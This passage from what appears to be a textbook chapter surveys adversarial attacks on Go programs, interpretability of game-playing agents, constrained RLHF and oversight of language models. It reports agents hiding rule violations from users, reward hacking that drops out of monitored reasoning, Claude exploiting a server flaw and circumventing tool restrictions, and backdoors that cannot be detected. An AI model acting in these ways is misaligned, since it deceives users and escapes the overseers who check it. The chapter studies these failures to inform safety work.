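A policy can also fail in situations that were possible in training but almost never occurred. KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat it. The opponents could make only legal moves, but during training they could query a frozen copy of KataGo's network to see how it would respond.

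When KataGo chose moves directly from its network, without searching ahead, their first opponent won 99.9% of games by getting it to end the game too early. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and repeated the training. The next opponent got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

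This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo far stronger than the best humans. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Human amateurs could beat the opponent. A Go expert on the research team studied the opponent's games and used the same strategy, without a computer's help, to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

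Many people had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting these weaknesses. Years of ordinary games can therefore leave a failure undiscovered even when a determined opponent can cause it almost every time. However, a trained opponent's win rate doesn't measure how often a policy would fail in ordinary use, where conditions such as the weather around a helicopter aren't chosen to defeat it. These results matter most where someone might attack the policy, or where a single rare failure would be intolerable.

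KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, and the original opponent soon lost almost every game. After the opponent trained further against the improved version, it won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*) then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own approach, with much more training on such positions. The second alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. In the table, "search" means the number of positions that the defended program examined per move.

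| Defence | Search | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The two results for the nine-round defence come from different opponents. The one that won 81% of games was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, but it won only 4% when that program searched 4,096 positions. The defences made attacks require more computing power, and each protected well against the attacks it had trained on. They failed against new variants, most of which still involved a ring of stones and looked much the same to a human player.

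Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself gains little from exploring strategies that neither side uses. They think a robust Go program is possible but would need a much larger collection of attacks or a different way of training.

A fair test of a defence therefore needs opponents trained against that defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports the same pattern outside Go, based on tests of six defended agents against 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5% of attackers for one agent overlapped little with the strongest 5% for another, so an agent may resist a standard set of attackers only because the set lacks those that are strongest against it.

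Wang and colleagues also looked inside KataGo for the source of the weakness. They compared two boards that were identical except for one stone, which completed the ring. The network's internal signals were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. Training on the attack changed the same channels. This narrowed down where the problem might lie but did not explain the mistake or provide a fix.

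### Finding objects in a network

A channel in an image-processing network is a grid of numbers, called activations, with one number for each region of the image. Researchers can try to work out what a channel represents by collecting the images that activate it most strongly. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) did this for a network that played the original version of CoinRun.

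The researchers ran the agent, recorded a few thousand images along with one layer's activations, and used a standard statistical method to reduce the layer's 32 channels to a handful of main patterns. They then labelled each pattern by hand, based on the parts of the images where it was strongest. Some patterns responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left.

To find out whether a pattern mattered, they calculated how much each activation contributed to the network's estimate of success. If $a$ stands for the activations in the layer and $F(a)$ for the estimate that follows from them, the contributions are

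$$\text{contribution}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

and they add up to $F(a) - F(0)$, the difference from the estimate with all activations at zero. For example, suppose $F = 0.5 + 0.4a_1 - 0.3a_2$, where $a_1$ responds to coins and $a_2$ to buzzsaws. With $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0.5$, the coin contributes +0.40, the buzzsaw contributes −0.15, and the estimate is 0.75.

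With this method, the researchers could usually explain the agent's failures, which occurred in about one level in 200. In one case, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The agent had no memory, so it jumped as if the buzzsaw were not there. In another, harmless case, the estimated chance of success briefly rose from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

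A label may fit the images and still be wrong about what the network does with the pattern. Hilton and colleagues therefore edited the weights so that later layers no longer received a chosen pattern. If $v$ is the direction in the activations that corresponds to the pattern, multiplying by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes everything along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. If the label is right, the edited agent should collide with that object more often and otherwise play as before. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed because of each hazard.

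| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw pattern | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the left-moving enemy pattern | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits had the predicted effects. The rise in collisions with enemies moving right may be due to enemies that changed direction. An agent that could not see buzzsaws at all (last row) failed 32% of levels, compared with 13% for the edited agent, so the explanation must have missed other ways the network detected them. Repeated editing never made the agent more than about half blind to buzzsaws without damaging its other abilities.

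The patterns were also much easier to understand in the third of the network's five image-processing layers than in the others. More varied training made them easier to understand too. Two researchers judged about 84% of the patterns to be interpretable in networks trained on 100,000 levels, but only about 20% in networks trained on 100, though their ratings were subjective and varied widely. The networks trained on 100 levels also completed fewer than two thirds of new levels, compared with over 99% for those trained on 100,000. If this holds more generally, inspection will work worst on the policies most likely to fail in new situations.

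Showing that an agent's network recognizes an object does not show what the agent is aiming for. The coin was at the end of every level in the game that Hilton and colleagues studied, as in Langosco and colleagues' training levels. An agent whose network has a clear internal pattern for coins can still run past a coin placed elsewhere.

### Locating a plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a good player has to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network that plays the game well makes plans internally, although nobody had given it a model of the game or a planning procedure.

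They first chose two facts that a plan would have to contain. For each square, these were the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". To look for these facts in the network, they used linear probes. A linear probe takes the 32 activations $g$ for one square in one layer and computes a score for each possible answer $k$:

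$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. The researchers fitted the vectors $w_k$ to 3,000 recorded episodes, then tested them on 1,000 others. The probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes given only the board. That comparison matters because a probe might compute the plan itself rather than detect the agent's. With only 160 parameters, these probes also couldn't memorise much.

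The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate, which suggests the network was still improving its plan. In some puzzles, the network appeared to plan an obvious route and then replace it with a longer one.

A probe can also detect information that the network contains but never uses. To test whether the plans affected the agent's actions, Bush and colleagues added the vector for a chosen answer to the activations for a square:

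$$g' = g + w_k$$

This raises the probe's score for that answer by $\lVert w_k \rVert^2$. If the network uses the same information, its behaviour should change too. The researchers designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, then marked squares on the short route as "never" and pointed the agent towards the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

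| What the intervention redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random vectors, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

The results are good evidence that the network acts on these plans. Disturbing the network with random vectors also sometimes sent the agent the long way round, so a control is necessary.

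### Reading the channels one by one

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler description of a similar Sokoban network. They inspected all 96 channels of its memory by hand and found that many directly represented movement in one direction. For example, if a "right" channel is active on a square, the network plans to push a box on that square to the right.

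| What the channels represent | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Paths of boxes | 20 |
| Paths of the agent | 10 |
| Paths in several directions combined | 29 |
| The next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label found | 21 |

To test the labels, they repeatedly erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3%. Changing the channels directly also controlled the agent's actions better than using probes, with a success rate of 86.3% against 82.5% for box movements and 53.2% against 20.7% for the agent's own movements. The probes had partly relied on channels that were correlated with the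 plan but did not cause the agent's actions.

The weights between channels show how the network makes a plan. The network first activates squares next to boxes and targets. Other weights then extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. Where two paths compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

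This explanation was detailed enough to predict the effect of changing the network's weights. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and its paths faded out on larger ones. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, it solved a puzzle on a 40 by 40 board. They also found a small difference between the training reward and what the network computes. The reward penalized every step, but the path channels don't record path length. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect to a target sooner, and the researchers used this mechanism to make it take a longer route.

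Even here, more than a fifth of the channels have no label, and the supposedly unimportant ones still affected performance. Sokoban is also a favourable case because the network's memory has the same layout as the board, so a researcher can lay a channel over the puzzle and see a path. A helicopter's velocity and tilt have no such layout. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four more networks, but all had the same design and played the same game.

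### What this means for the 2012 claim

Researchers have worked out which objects one network recognises and which plans another follows, and they confirmed both findings through interventions. García and Fernández's claim is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can extract any knowledge from network weights. However, each finding took a great deal of expert work on a small network and left part of that network unexplained.

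Automation may reduce the work. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a policy to find the parts of GPT-2 small, an early language model, that produce a given behaviour. After training on twelve behaviours, the policy found the known parts for others without a new search, but methods that search separately for each behaviour found smaller sets of parts with less computation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes this kind of research as "largely a qualitative science" that depends heavily on human judgement.

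The original claim concerned only the known space, the states an agent has relevant experience of. None of the studies of CoinRun or Sokoban recovered this space from the weights. They also dealt mainly with finished networks. If an agent were still exploring, someone would have to check after each update that the labels still applied. Inspection is more useful for a finished policy, where it can suggest what to test. For example, a tester who knows that the CoinRun agent forgets hidden buzzsaws can hide more of them. These networks produce only actions and estimates, so testers can't read their written reasoning, which might be a shortcut with a language model.

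Inspection is harder still if someone has deliberately hidden a behaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a behaviour in a classifier that no efficient test of its outputs can detect. They also proved that, for certain learning methods based on random features, even full access to the weights and training data does not help. The proofs concern classifiers and deliberate sabotage, so they don't imply that accidental flaws in a policy are equally hard to find.

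## Language models as policies trained by reward

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. That training is policy search, with the same loop of trying a policy, scoring the result and changing the weights. Unlike the networks that flew helicopters or played Sokoban, a language model can write out readable intermediate steps before it acts.

### Text as states and actions

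A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, meaning the user's request $x$ and the tokens already written. The action is the next token $y_t$, and the policy is the network's probability for each possible token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

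If the model only writes, its environment is trivial, because each token it chooses is just added to the text. If it works as an agent, some tokens form a tool call, such as a command to run a program or open a web page, and the result comes back as new text. Like the wind in the helicopter example, that result is outside the model's control.

The policy gradient works as it does for a robot, with tokens as the actions. In a programming task, the reward $R(x,y)$ might be 1 if the code passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. To reduce the scatter in the gradient estimates, developers often sample several responses to the same request and subtract the average reward from each one's reward. If three of eight responses pass, the average is 0.375, so the update multiplies every token's gradient by 0.625 in the passing responses and by −0.375 in the others. Because all the tokens in a response share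 one score, the update also reinforces any bad habits in a passing response.

The search starts from a network that has already learned to predict text, much as Koppejan and Whiteson started evolution from a safe baseline. Many methods also subtract a penalty for moving away from this starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a weight $\beta$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is then

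$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, if a response scores 1 point higher than the alternatives, its probability relative to theirs increases by a factor of about 22,000. A response that originally had a probability of one in a million ends up at about 2%. This kind of penalty keeps the text fluent but does not stop a rare harmful response from becoming common if it earns a higher reward.

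### Danger without a boundary

The helicopter's designers could define a crash with four numerical limits, but no such limits exist for harmful text. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character, and either could be the dangerous answer, depending on the drug. A correct description of a poison may help both a doctor and a murderer. For an agent with tools, deleting a folder may be what the user asked for or a disaster. The harm often happens after the episode has ended, so the training process cannot record it.

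So the cost signal has to come from judgement, and people are too slow to score millions of responses. Developers train another network to imitate human judgement, and that network makes mistakes. Policy search tends to exploit these mistakes, just as it exploits errors in a learned model of a machine. In the calculation above, the one-in-a-million response becomes just as common if its extra point is a scoring error.

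Some remedies that work for small policies cannot be used on language models because the networks are too large. Even a modest language model has several billion weights, while the small helicopter network has 320, and proofs about control systems mostly cover networks with a few thousand.

One advantage of training a language model rather than a robot is that a harmful sentence does no damage if nobody reads it. The model can therefore make most of its mistakes during training without causing harm, as long as its tools are not connected to real systems.

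### A cost limit for harmful responses

Dai, Pan and colleagues applied the constrained Markov decision process to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. A single ranking mixes helpfulness with harm, although a refusal may be both the less helpful response and the less harmful one. Dai and colleagues therefore asked annotators to judge the two separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements.

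The annotators also labelled each response as harmful or harmless. If $y_h$ is the more harmful response of a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the cost model $C$ minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_h) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_h\, C(y_h)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and each $s$ is 1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term trains the model to assign a higher cost to the more harmful response in each pair. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, so zero becomes a learned substitute for the missing boundary. Training then maximises the policy's expected reward, with a Lagrange multiplier keeping its expected cost below a limit.

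Dai and colleagues applied this to Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion weights, in three rounds. The share of harmful responses to their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.45%, and helpfulness also improved. This is strong evidence that the method can change behaviour on prompts like those in training, though the original model had almost no safety training.

A limit on average cost has an extra weakness for language models. A robot's cost is never negative, but a very safe response has a cost well below zero. If nine refusals each have a cost of −5 and one dangerous answer has a cost of 40, the average is −0.5, which meets a limit of zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method penalises the violation on each prompt, so excess caution on one request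 can't offset harm on another. In the example, counting only positive costs gives an average of 4, which exceeds the limit. They report better safety than strong existing methods.

A model's average cost on a limited sample may be below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method trains the model against a stricter limit than the real one, then tests the finished model and accepts it only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is within the real limit. Suppose the limit is 0, and 1,000 test responses have an average cost of −0.05 with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% upper bound is about $-0.05 + 1.645/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.002$, so the model fails. With an average of −0.06 it would pass. They proved that the chance of accepting an unsafe model stays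 below a level the designer chooses, and tried the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights.

That proof defines "unsafe" by the cost model's scores. If the cost model rates a subtly dangerous answer as harmless, the multiplier, the pessimistic limit and the final test all treat it as safe.

### Reading the reasoning

Many recent models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that precedes the answer or tool call and can reveal things the answer conceals. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its chain of thought, the model identified the rule that applied, noted that it was permitted to refuse, and discussed hiding a violation from the user. It then broke the rule and concealed this in its reply.

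Anyone can read the chain of thought without knowing what a single weight does, but the policy produces it token by token as a series of actions, so the same updates that change the answers can also change the chain of thought. It may therefore be only a partial answer to García and Fernández.

It therefore matters a great deal how far a model can vary its reasoning without changing its behaviour. The written reasoning can leave out the steps of a task unless the task is so hard that the model must write them out to complete it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and better at it than any current model as of October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

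### A penalty on what the grader can read

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't do the job. The affected run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, gives the measurements.

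| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as their features did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 would have been silent and 89 discussed. By the end there would have been 126, with 46 silent and 80 discussed. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled and discussed ones fallen by only a tenth, yet a monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement.

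The policy gradient explains how this can happen. In an imaginary programming task, an honest attempt passes the tests 40% of the time and a shortcut always passes. The grader subtracts 0.8 if the reasoning mentions the shortcut.

| Behaviour | Share at the start | Test reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 50% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, discussed | 44% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
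| Shortcut, not mentioned | 6% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average total is about 0.35. Discussed shortcuts score below it and become rarer. Honest attempts score slightly above it, so at first the penalty seems to work. But silent shortcuts score far above it and their share grows fastest, which raises the average. Once there is more than one silent shortcut for every three discussed ones, the average exceeds 0.4 and the updates begin to discourage honest attempts too.

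This process doesn't require the model to plan to deceive anyone, only that some shortcuts go unmentioned by chance, as 11.2% did at the start of Google's run, and that these receive more reward than the ones the model mentions. The reward advantage can also be small. Going from 11.2% to 36.4% multiplies the odds that a shortcut goes unmentioned by about 4.5, and an advantage that raised those odds by 1% per update would produce that increase in about 150 updates.

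Penalising the shortcut itself would avoid the problem in the example, because both kinds would then score 0.2. But the grader would have to recognise shortcuts in the code, and any it missed would still earn full reward. If the model could not take the shortcut without writing about it, penalising the text would suppress the behaviour too.

Google's evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less in its reasoning is stronger than its evidence that the penalty increased shortcuts. Hacking-related terms stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer read the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused their decline in the first run. Shortcuts may well have increased in the second run too, without any penalty, but the quoted figures don't show whether they did. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in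 its reasoning.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a quantitative framework called trait selection decomposition. It describes which training pressures make a trait, such as reward hacking, more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups. Using the framework requires a reliable way to recognise the trait, but not an explanation of the model's weights.

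*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. After Google's experience, it is natural to check whether any such figure comes from the models' work or from their own account of it.

### Finishing the task despite a restriction

A model can also cause harm while developers are testing it, if its tools reach the real world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups incidents with its Claude models into four categories. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites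 belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

In most of these cases, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Training that rewards only completed tasks could produce this habit, although the incidents alone do not establish the cause. Suppose a completed task receives a reward of 1. If a restriction blocks the task, stopping receives 0, while a workaround that succeeds 30% of the time receives 0.3 on average.

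A developer could remove the incentive by offering a reward of 0.35 for stopping, but stopping would then also be the best choice on every permitted task that the model completes less than 35% of the time. The model would give up too easily, like the robots that met their cost limits by standing still. To avoid that, the grader has to identify which tasks are really blocked, and therefore which workarounds are violations rather than ingenuity. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about permitted actions might have prevented some of the incidents, but people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

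Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic had already added to detect attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### What outside reviewers could conclude

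Before relying on a model, a developer has to judge whether it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. One claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe misalignment throughout its models' behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this claim with experience from earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of the training the models actually received, and an alignment assessment of those models.

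Anthropic judges that each of these makes such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that together they make it "very unlikely". That is reasonable to the extent that they fail independently. If each of four checks would miss a misaligned model 30% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. If they shared a blind spot, that figure could be as high as 30%. Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, which could be one such blind spot. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass several checks for the same reason.

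Written reasoning may also be weaker evidence than it appears. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* has a section headed "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot", so the problem in Google's small run extends beyond Google. Over the year, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

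Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

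These reviewers could reach a conclusion about harm even if they reached none about the policy. A small drone that cannot lift a heavy load will not drop one on anyone, whatever its network has learned. But that reasoning no longer holds once the drone has stronger motors, and language models' capabilities have been rising quickly.

The review was also light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it requested no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access, including a private version of the report and extensive other data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which deals with models speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models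 might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
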